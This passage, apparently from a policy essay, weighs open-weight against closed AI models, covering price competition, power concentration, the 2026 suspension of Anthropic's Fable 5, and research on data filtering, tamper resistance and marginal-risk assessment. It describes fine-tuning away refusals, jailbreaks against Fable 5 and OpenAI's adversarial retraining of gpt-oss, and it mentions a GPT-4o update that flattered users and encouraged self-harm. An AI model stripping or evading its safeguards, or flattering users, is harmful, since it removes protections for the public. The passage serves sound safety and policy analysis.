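The finding helps researchers build stronger safeguards, but it also lets anyone who downloads a model remove the existing ones with little computing. The thirteen models ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights, and none was the best model of its day. Much research into how models work can likewise be done on small ones.

But researchers can't use a small model to study abilities that only large ones have, and findings about one model may not hold for another. Brooks wants auditors to be able to check that a model doesn't, for instance, plant hidden backdoors in the code it writes. They have to examine the model people use, because a study of Google's open Gemma won't show whether Claude plants backdoors. Closed developers could give researchers this access without publishing the weights, but the developers would then choose the researchers.

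### Competition and the July 2026 letter

Open models can also lower prices for people who never use them. TechCentral.ie reports that cheap Chinese open models led American companies to cut their prices and build cheaper models. In November 2026, Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 at 20% less than its predecessor, according to Inc. Russia. Closed rivals also compete on price, so it is hard to say how much of this is due to open weights. But Anthropic has warned investors, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that customers may move to cheaper options, including open-weight models.

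That pressure mainly affects prices for work that an open model can do. A good open translation model gives nobody a reason to charge less for the best programming model. To hold down the prices of the best closed models, open models have to be nearly as capable.

Supporters of open weights made most of these arguments in an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026). Microsoft's copy lists more than 250 signatories, mostly companies. They include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon, but not Anthropic. Many of the other signatories host open models or sell the hardware that runs them.

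The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. They say open weights also increase competition and free customers from dependence on one provider. They acknowledge that a developer loses control of a model on release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they oppose a ban, because defenders need models comparable to those of attackers, and because closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They ask the government to give researchers and start-ups more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

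The letter partly supports a split. It recommends that organisations match each job to the right model, "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems" and using efficient, specialised models for everything else. If that is good advice, most everyday uses of AI don't need an open frontier model. The letter also doesn't commit signatories to publish anything, which helps explain how OpenAI and Google could sign it while keeping their strongest models closed.

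However, the advice is about which model to use for a task, and the signatories draw no conclusion from it about which models to publish. They also warn against leaving advanced AI to a few closed providers and want policymakers to keep "the frontier plural". A split that keeps frontier models closed could be consistent with the advice and still produce the concentration they warn against.

### The concentration-of-power argument

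Brooks made that objection in August 2025, after OpenAI released the open model gpt-oss and, two days later, the stronger, closed GPT-5. He saw American companies converging on releasing weaker models openly and keeping their most advanced ones closed, and he feared an economy in which people must "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies". A year later, in *The Future is for Everyone*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a broader case for spreading AI widely. Their combined argument runs roughly as follows.

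1. The most capable AI will give whoever controls it a large economic and political advantage.
2. If developers publish only lesser models, everyone else will have to rent the best ones from a few companies.
3. Those companies, or a government that can command them, will then decide who may use the best AI, at what price and for what.
4. Competition between the companies and public oversight won't restrain them enough.
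5. Publishing the weights of frontier models would spread that control more widely.

Zuckerberg supports the first step with a thought experiment. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when they were in the wrong, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are today. This is a forecast, since it concerns AI far beyond current models. In today's usage data, most requests go to models well below the best, which suggests that people can do a great deal without frontier models. But they rely on the best models for programming, which is part of how companies build the next generation of AI.

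The second step is almost true by definition, though open models currently tend to match rented ones within months. Zuckerberg replies that even a two-month lead is incredibly valuable.

Recent events support the third step. The US government had Fable 5 taken offline, and closed models refused many of Hugging Face's requests after the July attack. Both cases show that someone other than the user can decide what the user may do with a rented model, and when, though neither shows a company abusing its position for gain.

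Supporters of a split can object more strongly to the fourth step, because the frontier isn't a monopoly. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025, and that none of the ten leading models in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. A company that abused its customers in such a market could lose them quickly. But competition protects customers better against high prices than against something all the competitors do, such as obeying the same government or refusing the same requests.

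Public oversight might address some of the problems that competition doesn't. A government could treat frontier AI like the electricity supply and require companies to serve everyone on published terms. But Brookings warns that a handful of dominant companies may gain influence over their regulators. Government oversight also won't reassure anyone whose main fear is government control.

Companies have begun to offer their own oversight. Zuckerberg says Meta's board of directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He presents this as a limit on his power, but a board is not a public body, and he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled.

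The last step is the weakest, because few people can afford to run a frontier model even when the weights are free. Most people will rent a model the size of Kimi K3 from a host, just as they rent Claude from Anthropic, but they will have a choice of hosts. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 companies selling access to models at the start of 2025 and 90 by the end, most of them serving open models. Control over an open model is spread over dozens of companies and anyone else who can pay for the machines. That is a real improvement on control by one company, though it falls far short of giving everyone control.

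Access to the same weights doesn't give everyone equal power, and Zuckerberg's own argument about misuse depends on this. He says that defenders such as the police and the military will have more computing power than criminals, and so will get "significantly more intelligence from the same models". By the same reasoning, a large company will get more out of a published model than a small company or a private citizen will. Brooks concedes that frontier models require immense capital, that perhaps only companies with other lucrative businesses can afford to give them away, and that those companies may stop. If they do, the weights already public won't give anyone the means to train the next model.

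Zuckerberg's essay is also a better argument for wide access than for open weights. He mostly describes services that Meta would run, including a free version for billions of people, and promises to release only "some" open models. People who use such a service depend on Meta just as Anthropic's customers depend on Anthropic.

Other critics doubt that spreading the power would be safe. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* compares advanced AI to the dragons in a television series about a ruling family that splits into two camps, each with its own dragons, and suggests that several holders of a superweapon may be worse than one. Its writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Zuckerberg expects rivals with equal tools to check each other, as they do in markets and courts. That works when each side can defend itself against the others, but whether this is possible with cyberattacks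 and biological weapons is disputed.

Brooks would let governments require independent tests and a documented decision before a frontier release, and would restrict a model if it posed an unacceptable risk that no less drastic measure could reduce. When he wrote, though, he could still judge that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. The closed models whose cyber skills most worried Britain's AI Security Institute came out eight months later, so his position now has to rest more on the danger of concentrated power and less on weak evidence of misuse.

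That danger would grow if every developer adopted the split. A company that loses access to a closed model today can expect an open one of similar ability within months, mostly because Chinese developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai release their best models openly. If they too held back every model above a fixed level of dangerous capability, no open models above that level would follow. The better the split kept dangerous models out of circulation, the more everyone else would depend on competition and oversight to restrain the companies that held them.

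## What is lost when weights are public, and what training can restore

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. Hardly anyone disputes this, but people disagree about how much it matters. Controls on closed models fail too, and researchers are working on protections that would stay in the weights after release.

### Which controls survive publication

For Fable 5, which it released in June 2026, Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. It also added classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it analyses past use for patterns of misuse as well. Like other developers of closed models, it can close an account, correct a fault for all users at once or withdraw the model. Most of these controls work only while the model runs on the developer's computers:

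| Control | On a closed model | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in refusals | Apply to every user | Come with the download, but further training can remove them |
| Filters on requests and answers | Run on the developer's machines | The developer can supply them, but users can leave them out |
| Monitoring | Covers all use | Covers only use through a host that chooses to monitor |
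| Account bans | Cut a user off | Send the user to another host or to their own machine |
| Corrections | Reach everyone at once | Reach only people who install the new version |
| Withdrawal | Ends all use | Ends official downloads, while existing copies keep working |

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, illustrate the last two rows with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to GPT-4o, a closed model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which has open weights and which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

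Refusals are the only control in the table built into the weights, and they offer little protection. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. When AISI tested recent open-weight models on cyber tasks, safeguards barely interfered. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got round this. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, for instance when a company trains the model on its own harmless documents.

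Hosting companies could restore some of the lost controls. Most people who use a model as large as Kimi K3 rent it from a host, which can filter and monitor their requests. But the developer can't make every host do this, and someone intent on misuse can use one that doesn't.

### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was available to the general public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

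Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the order was an export control from the Commerce Department, and calls it the first known use of such powers against a particular frontier model.

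The order cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later attributed the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, as The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported. Fable 5 became available again the next day.

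The episode supports the premise. Anthropic withdrew a model from hundreds of millions of people almost at once, and less than three weeks later gave all of them a corrected version. If Fable 5 had been open-weight, the order could have stopped official downloads, but anyone who had downloaded it in the first three days would still have the original.

It is less clear that the withdrawal made anyone safer. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that several, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic has an interest in this finding, but if Anthropic is right, the order removed a monitored product while the same ability remained available in open weights that nobody can withdraw.

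The order targeted foreigners, but American customers lost access too, and users had no say in the matter. Other Claude models stayed available, so many customers could switch to a weaker one, but National Law Review warned that companies whose software called Fable 5 directly might face interruptions. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts, but it said this order met none of those conditions. A customer of a closed model therefore depends on the judgement of the developer and its government.

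### How much control a closed model gives in practice

People also get past the safeguards of closed models, which is called jailbreaking. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently prevent this completely. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government, AISI and private testers spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour, but Anthropic expects that someone eventually will.

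A jailbreak still gives an attacker less than a downloaded model does. Most jailbreaks unlock one narrow behaviour. They have to be used on the developer's machines, where monitoring may reveal them, and they stop working when the developer fixes the flaw. Someone who removes the refusals from a downloaded model can use all of the model's capabilities in private, for as long as they like, and can share the altered copy.

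Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity helps compare the two cases. It measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it requires and how easily people can find it. A published model without refusals would score high on the last three, since anyone can download the altered copy and use it for any task. But a jailbreak that scores zero for going beyond existing tools counts as harmless overall, whatever its other scores. By the same logic, losing control of a model does almost no harm if the model is weak, but could do great harm if it has rare and dangerous abilities.

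Controls on closed models also have drawbacks. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It intends to block penetration testing, in which security staff attack their own systems to find weaknesses, until it has a better way to recognise legitimate testers. It also requires Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate jailbreaks. Companies that want an open model for privacy are trying to avoid this kind of data retention.

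Theft would remove all of these controls at once, and Bengio and colleagues doubted that data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers. But a government that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, whereas publishing it would also give it to people who could never have stolen it. Keeping weights closed is therefore a better defence against criminals and lone individuals than against powerful states.

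Outsiders also can't check a closed developer's claims. While Fable 5 was offline, its customers and independent researchers couldn't repeat the Amazon test, so they had to rely on Anthropic's account of how serious the result was. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Open weights might therefore help outsiders find a fault sooner, even though no one can correct it in every copy.

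In practice, a closed developer gets a chance to notice misuse and correct mistakes. It also gets a few months before the same abilities become available without safeguards. AISI calls the risk from publishing a model with dangerous abilities "persistent and irreversible". In a statement that Anthropic published in July 2026, Amodei gave the same reasons for worrying about open weights, but he also called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good and said researchers may find ways to make open weights safer.

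### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data

Developers usually add safeguards after a model has learned most of what it knows. They may train it to refuse certain requests or to "unlearn" a subject. Both tend to suppress the knowledge without erasing it, so a little more training brings it back. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place.

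O'Brien and colleagues screened the data for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and for a shorter second stage that uses more specialised documents. They first had a language model extract key terms from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. A program then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of these terms. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two. For the rest, the researchers built a classifier to separate the worrying documents from ordinary biology.

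The stricter of the two filters deleted everything the keyword search had caught, without using the classifier. That was 8.4% of the documents in the first stage and 9.4% in the second. The milder filter used the classifier in the second stage and deleted only about 5% of the documents there. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered. They tested the models on questions about harmless biology related to biological weapons. Many of the questions were too easy to guess (always choosing the longest answer was right 46% of the time), so they set aside those that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version of the test in which the models were never shown the options side by side, and on it the filtered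 models did no better than chance. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general tests.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. The models still resisted relearning that knowledge after 10,000 training steps, whereas earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps at most, and often within a few dozen.

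This is a large improvement, though the attack took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 rounds can probably run thousands more. They expect finding suitable text to be harder. The set of documents and questions they used is fairly harmless but cost its makers more than $200,000, and a dangerous set could require scarcer expertise. But nobody has established how much text an attacker would need, or of what quality.

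Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and put the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well. A model that can search the web could find such passages by itself.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with a search tool could find the same passages without a model. That is partly fair, but they designed the questions to be easy for a layperson who has the summary. The test therefore doesn't show how much a filtered model would help a novice with a paper they can't understand, which is when they would most want help.

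It is also uncertain whether the result holds for models people would want to use. O'Brien and colleagues hadn't trained these models to hold a conversation, and the models were weaker than other open models of their size. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights. Casper and colleagues cite an ineffective attempt at filtering for gpt-oss and suspect that success depends on details developers rarely publish.

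Later work on how filtering scales is encouraging. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford, on models of up to 1.8 billion weights, in which filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds that a developer could put the missing material back at reasonable cost, while it would still be expensive for an adversary to do so. If so, a developer could publish a filtered model and prepare a fuller version for vetted users without repeating all the training.

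### Training models to resist tampering

Other researchers try to make a model resist retraining even if it was trained on the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, one of the best-known methods. After pretraining, the developer adds a small set of weights and trains them to scramble the model's internal calculations on harmful text but leave those on harmless text unchanged.

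Circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering against ordinary questions. But its effect quickly disappeared when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model, even on Wikipedia articles. Someone with no biological data could therefore undo it, perhaps without meaning to.

Circuit breaking helped with the main weakness of filtering. Models given both treatments mostly failed to answer the biology questions even with the relevant summary in the prompt. But when O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with a summary in the prompt, every defence they tested failed. They also tried adding false biology to the training data, hoping to mislead the model about dangerous subjects. This often improved the filtered models' test scores, perhaps because the models still learned from the false documents what biology questions look like.

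Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, moved the resistance training into pretraining. They trained on filtered data and mixed in steps that reversed the usual weight adjustment for medical text, so the model became worse at predicting it. Medicine was a stand-in for a dangerous subject. To bring a model with a billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

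Stronger suppression also did more damage to the knowledge Glarou and Jaggi wanted to keep, though the trade-off improved as the models grew. A twentyfold increase would matter most where suitable text is scarce. Medical papers are plentiful, so an attacker trying to restore medical knowledge could probably find enough.

These defences are hard to compare because researchers test them on different models and subjects, with attacks of different strength. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a crisis of evaluation and offers a common set of nine attacks, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models. Casper and colleagues doubt that any defence will be permanent. They argue that people can undo any model's safeguards with enough data and training, so the realistic aim is to make doing so burdensome.

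### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering produces one model that lacks the dangerous knowledge. A developer that also wants a version with the knowledge, for example for a vetted laboratory, would normally have to train a second model. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) propose a method called GRAM for getting both versions from one training run. The work comes from the software company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic.

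Before pretraining, the developer adds a module for each sensitive subject, made up of a small block of extra weights in every layer. Training on general text updates the model's general weights as usual. Training on virology text always updates the virology module, but updates the general weights only part of the time (about half, in the main experiment). Most of the specialised knowledge should then collect in the module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights, or leave it in place for trusted users.

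Roland and colleagues tested this on a model with 800 million weights. They trained it on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised or private code. To measure how much a model had lost, they compared it with an ordinary model trained on everything, using a figure called the compute ratio:

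compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict a subject equally well ÷ its full training

A ratio of 1 means the modified model predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary model. A ratio of 0.5 means it predicts as well as the ordinary model did halfway through training. In a first experiment with children's stories, a model with one topic's module deleted scored 0.61 on that topic and 0.99 on another topic whose module stayed in place. A model that had never seen stories on the deleted topic scored 0.65 on it.

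The 800-million-weight model gave similar results. Deleting a module removed the subject about as well as filtering did, with little effect on general performance. One training run produced a model with 16 possible combinations of the four subjects. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data by subject, GRAM did better than filtering, with an average ratio on deleted subjects of 0.60 compared with 0.85. This may be GRAM's most useful advantage, because real training data contains many documents that nobody has labelled correctly.

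Roland and colleagues also tried to restore the deleted knowledge, and GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering did. But they used only about half a million tokens, roughly 1/600 as many as O'Brien and colleagues used. They chose the amount to represent an attacker with limited means, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover part of the knowledge. In their main experiments, they also didn't test whether a model without the module could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

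The results seem to hold for larger models. Across seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, larger models fell further behind ordinary ones on the deleted subject. However, the compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge in their summary that, in absolute terms, larger models were still better than smaller ones at the subjects they were supposed to lack. A very large model without its virology module might therefore know more virology than a small ordinary model, so a developer would have to test its actual abilities before publishing it.

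GRAM is still far from practical use. Roland and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which may not show how well they carry out tasks. The researchers also don't know whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says Anthropic hasn't applied the method to any Claude model it offers and may never do so.

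If it did work at full scale, a developer could publish a strong model without its most dangerous knowledge and keep the complete version closed. The split would then divide models by subject as well as by general capability. Supporters of open weights would have reason to welcome this, since people could download a model much closer to the frontier.

Supporters of open weights may also have reason to worry about filtering. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) argues that it lets whoever trains a model suppress any information they dislike. A government could have developers remove information about a massacre as easily as information about a virus. Much of the appeal of open weights is that users can change what they don't like about a model. The better these methods resist tampering, the less users can restore of what a developer left out.

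### Why biology may be easier to filter than cybersecurity

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. It has worked less well against general tendencies, such as producing insults or going along with harmful requests, because a model doesn't need rare facts for those. Much of the biology that worries safety researchers seems to be precise knowledge, such as the properties of a particular virus, which a model is unlikely to work out from unrelated documents.

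Developers of specialised biological models already rely on filtering their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that the makers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. The makers of ESM3-open, which works with proteins, left out many viral proteins. Other researchers have since improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on the missing genomes. It is hard to say how much protection the filtering still gave, because nobody has an unfiltered Evo 2 to compare it with.

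Cybersecurity fits the pattern less well. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, and give offensive and defensive hacking as their example. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic says the technique that led to the suspension was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Programmers ask for this every day, and a developer can't remove the ability without making the model worse at programming.

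Roland and colleagues' experiment doesn't settle the matter, even though cybersecurity was one of their four subjects. Their cybersecurity texts were academic papers, and the general training data still contained a lot of computer code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting papers about security, but a larger model built the same way might still be able to find a vulnerability in a program. Long attacks also require planning over many steps, a general skill that developers want their models to have. AISI couldn't tell whether open models got stuck in its simulated attacks because they lacked cyber skill or couldn't sustain a long plan.

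A filter on requests can at least take into account what the user is asking for and who they are. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 allow users to debug code and analyze malicious software but not to write exploits, and Anthropic hopes to relax some of the blocks for people it can identify as legitimate. A filter on training data has to treat everyone the same, since the developer applies it before anyone has used the model. If Z.ai had somehow removed all knowledge of hacking from GLM, the model would have been less useful to criminals, but also to Hugging Face when it was under attack.

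A developer may therefore be able to make a strong model safer to publish by removing its knowledge of dangerous biology, though this would make it less useful to legitimate virologists. No comparable method yet exists for cybersecurity, so a developer whose model is dangerously good at hacking still has to choose between publishing that ability and keeping the weights closed.

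## Marginal risk: what a release adds to what already exists

A developer can't decide whether to publish a model that is good at hacking just by asking whether criminals could use it. Criminals already have search engines, older hacking tools and every model that others have published. The developer has to estimate the marginal risk of its own release:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

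The marginal risk of releasing a model is the expected harm if it is released minus the expected harm if it is kept closed. Expected harm is the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all outcomes. Nobody can observe both terms, because a developer either publishes the model or doesn't. The second term is also a forecast, since it depends on what other developers will publish and how well people will defend themselves in the meantime. The case for a split depends on the marginal risk being large for frontier models.

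The framework that later assessments build on comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. A policy brief had already advised comparing open models with closed ones or with older technologies, as *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts. Kapoor and colleagues turned that advice into six steps:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
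2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models.
4. Give evidence of what open models add to the risk, given those defences.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six incomplete. They point out that these six hadn't shown open models to be adding to the dangers, which doesn't mean the dangers were small. Some of the researchers worked at organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face. But when the team applied the steps itself, it got one reassuring result and one worrying one.

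Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws. Attackers had long had free programs for this, and defenders could run the same programs first and fix what they found. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models wouldn't shift the balance toward attackers. The models of 2026 have cast doubt on those assumptions.

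The clearest harm that Kapoor and colleagues found was sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had made such images possible for years, but open image models let people with no skill produce them, and can be fine-tuned to depict a specific person. Many of these models run on a phone or a laptop, so a rule that held back only frontier models would not have reduced this harm. A split is meant to prevent rarer and graver harms, so this one has to be addressed by other rules, such as penalties for distributing the images.

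### Choosing a baseline

The harm to expect without a release depends on what attackers would use instead. The weakest alternative is web search. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models did not give people significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. In a later trial, however, novices who could use several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search. Zhang cites this trial in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University.

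Compared with the web, then, AI models now seem to add a lot. But that comparison measures what all AI models have added together, so it overstates the effect of any single release. An attacker who couldn't download the new model could still download one released a month earlier.

Existing open-weight models are usually a better guide to what an attacker would do if the developer held back a new model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend comparing the new model with these models and with closed ones. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the model developer Z.ai jointly produced the framework. Tse and colleagues consider the added risk minimal if a model only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get elsewhere. They add that most evaluations still don't make the comparison systematically.

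A developer choosing between publishing a model and selling access to it also needs to compare the open release with the same model kept closed. By that comparison, the release adds whatever harm the closed version's safeguards would have prevented. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that the safeguards work, since publishing the weights adds little risk if anyone can quickly jailbreak the closed version. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap between a model's dangerous abilities with and without safeguards widens as models get larger. If that holds, opening a large model gives up more protection than opening a small one, which is what the case for a split assumes.

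### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before August 2025, developers of open-weight models typically reported how often the released version refused dangerous requests. Those figures are of little use in assessing a model that anyone can retrain. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how an OpenAI team tried to make the larger version of gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before the company published it.

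Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with a web browser, and in hacking, with a command line. They left out AI self-improvement, a third danger covered by OpenAI's safety framework, because they judged the model too far from a high level of that ability.

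The biology tests covered practical laboratory knowledge, mistakes in experimental procedures and biological threats. The retrained model beat OpenAI's closed o3 by one point on one of the four internal tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had placed o3 below its High threshold, the level at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On four other tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1 with web browsing.

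It was generally the most capable open-weight model, though mostly by a small margin. It roughly tied with Moonshot's Kimi K2 on practical knowledge and slightly beat R1 at spotting mistakes in procedures. It was clearly ahead of all the other open models only on a new test of troubleshooting laboratory work.

The hacking results were weaker. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 security puzzles and tested it on harder, professional ones. Its score rose only slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. No model, including o3, completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional set. An attacker can make that many attempts offline, but on a live system the failures might give them away. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as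 managing time badly and giving up too early, which developers of all kinds of AI agents have good reason to fix.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but wouldn't significantly advance the frontier, and their results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. They didn't retrain the rival open models as they did gpt-oss, so they probably overstated gpt-oss's lead. But their training sets were fairly small and most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, so a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

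On one of the tests, which asked for long answers about biological threats, the apparent risk depends almost entirely on the baseline:

| What the attacker would otherwise use | How the retrained gpt-oss compares |
|---|---|
| A model whose refusals work | Far better: the version with safeguards refused and scored 0, while the retrained one beat the experts' score of about 20% |
| Other open-weight models, with refusals bypassed | About the same, within the margin of error |
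| o3 without refusals | Worse |

The first row supports keeping the model closed, while the other two support publishing it. OpenAI could reasonably rely on the second row, because those rival models were already public and nobody could withdraw them.

That reasoning doesn't apply to a frontier release. gpt-oss passed because open rivals were nearly as good, and a model ahead of every open rival can't pass on those grounds. Such a model would add capability to what anyone can download, but it would add harm only if the extra capability removed an obstacle that was stopping attackers.

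Later models have also changed what both comparisons mean. o3 was below High, so a model weaker than o3 probably was too. But OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, which it released a month before gpt-oss, as High in biology, and closed models have become much stronger since. A new open model could therefore be weaker than the best closed model and still be dangerous. The open baseline has also risen, from Kimi K2 when gpt-oss was released to K3.1 Pro in December 2026, so a model far more capable than gpt-oss could now be judged a small addition.

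### When the baseline moves

Suppose evaluators rate models on a danger scale, the most dangerous open model scores 40, and a developer may release any model that scores at most 3 points above the most dangerous one already open. If each new release adds 2 points, the first ten all pass this test of marginal risk, but together they raise the highest score from 40 to 60.

Wallace and colleagues warned of this themselves, and Bengio and colleagues make the same point about successive releases. Real scores are also unlikely to track harm so evenly. Nine of the steps might make no practical difference, and the tenth might remove the last obstacle to an attack even though it looks no larger than the others.

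An absolute ceiling would stop the climb. If nobody may publish a model that scores above 55, the eighth release fails, however close it is to the seventh. Tse and colleagues similarly propose that developers suspend the release of any model that crosses "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. It is hard to know where to put those lines. They would set them partly by how well a society can withstand and recover from attacks, so a model that is too dangerous one year could become acceptable the next as defences improve. This is sensible, but it gives developers who want to release a model one more estimate to dispute.

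If the baseline date were fixed, developers would always have to compare a new model with the best open model on that date. If they could exceed that model's score by at most 10 points, the sixth release, with a score of 52, would fail. Evaluators would not need to know exactly where serious harm begins. However, the comparison would become less realistic every year, because it would count abilities that attackers could already download as risk added by the new model.

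The third remedy is to track the total change and reconsider the rules when it grows large. With a review after every 6 points, the first would come after the third release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold. But many companies contribute to the trend, and a developer that contributed 2 of the 20 points has little reason to act on the other 18.

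Their framework also has a moving baseline. It bases scrutiny on a model's distance from the closed frontier, with outside audits for open models that exceed it and simplified tests for those well below it. If closed models gain 20 points while open ones gain 15, the open ones qualify for lighter scrutiny even though they have become more dangerous. The red lines should still rule out a model that goes too far, but simplified tests are more likely to miss that it has crossed one.

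### If someone else will publish anyway

A developer might accept that its model is dangerous and still argue that holding it back is pointless, because another laboratory will soon publish one just as capable. This argument has some merit, since if a rival will publish an equivalent model in four months, the first developer's release only brings the harm forward by four months.

The same reasoning applies to the benefits. If the rival's model will give hospitals, researchers and start-ups the same abilities in four months, the first developer's release also brings the benefits forward by only four months. The rival's release therefore reduces both the harm and the benefit that publishing would add, so it isn't by itself a reason to publish.

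The value of those months depends partly on how defenders use them. Suppose a published model causes 10 units of harm a month until defenders have spent four months preparing for it, and 2 units a month after that. If the developer publishes now, the total over a year is 56 units. If it waits and the rival publishes after four months, the total is 16 units (40 fewer) if defenders prepare during the wait, but 48 (only 8 fewer) if they start preparing when the rival publishes.

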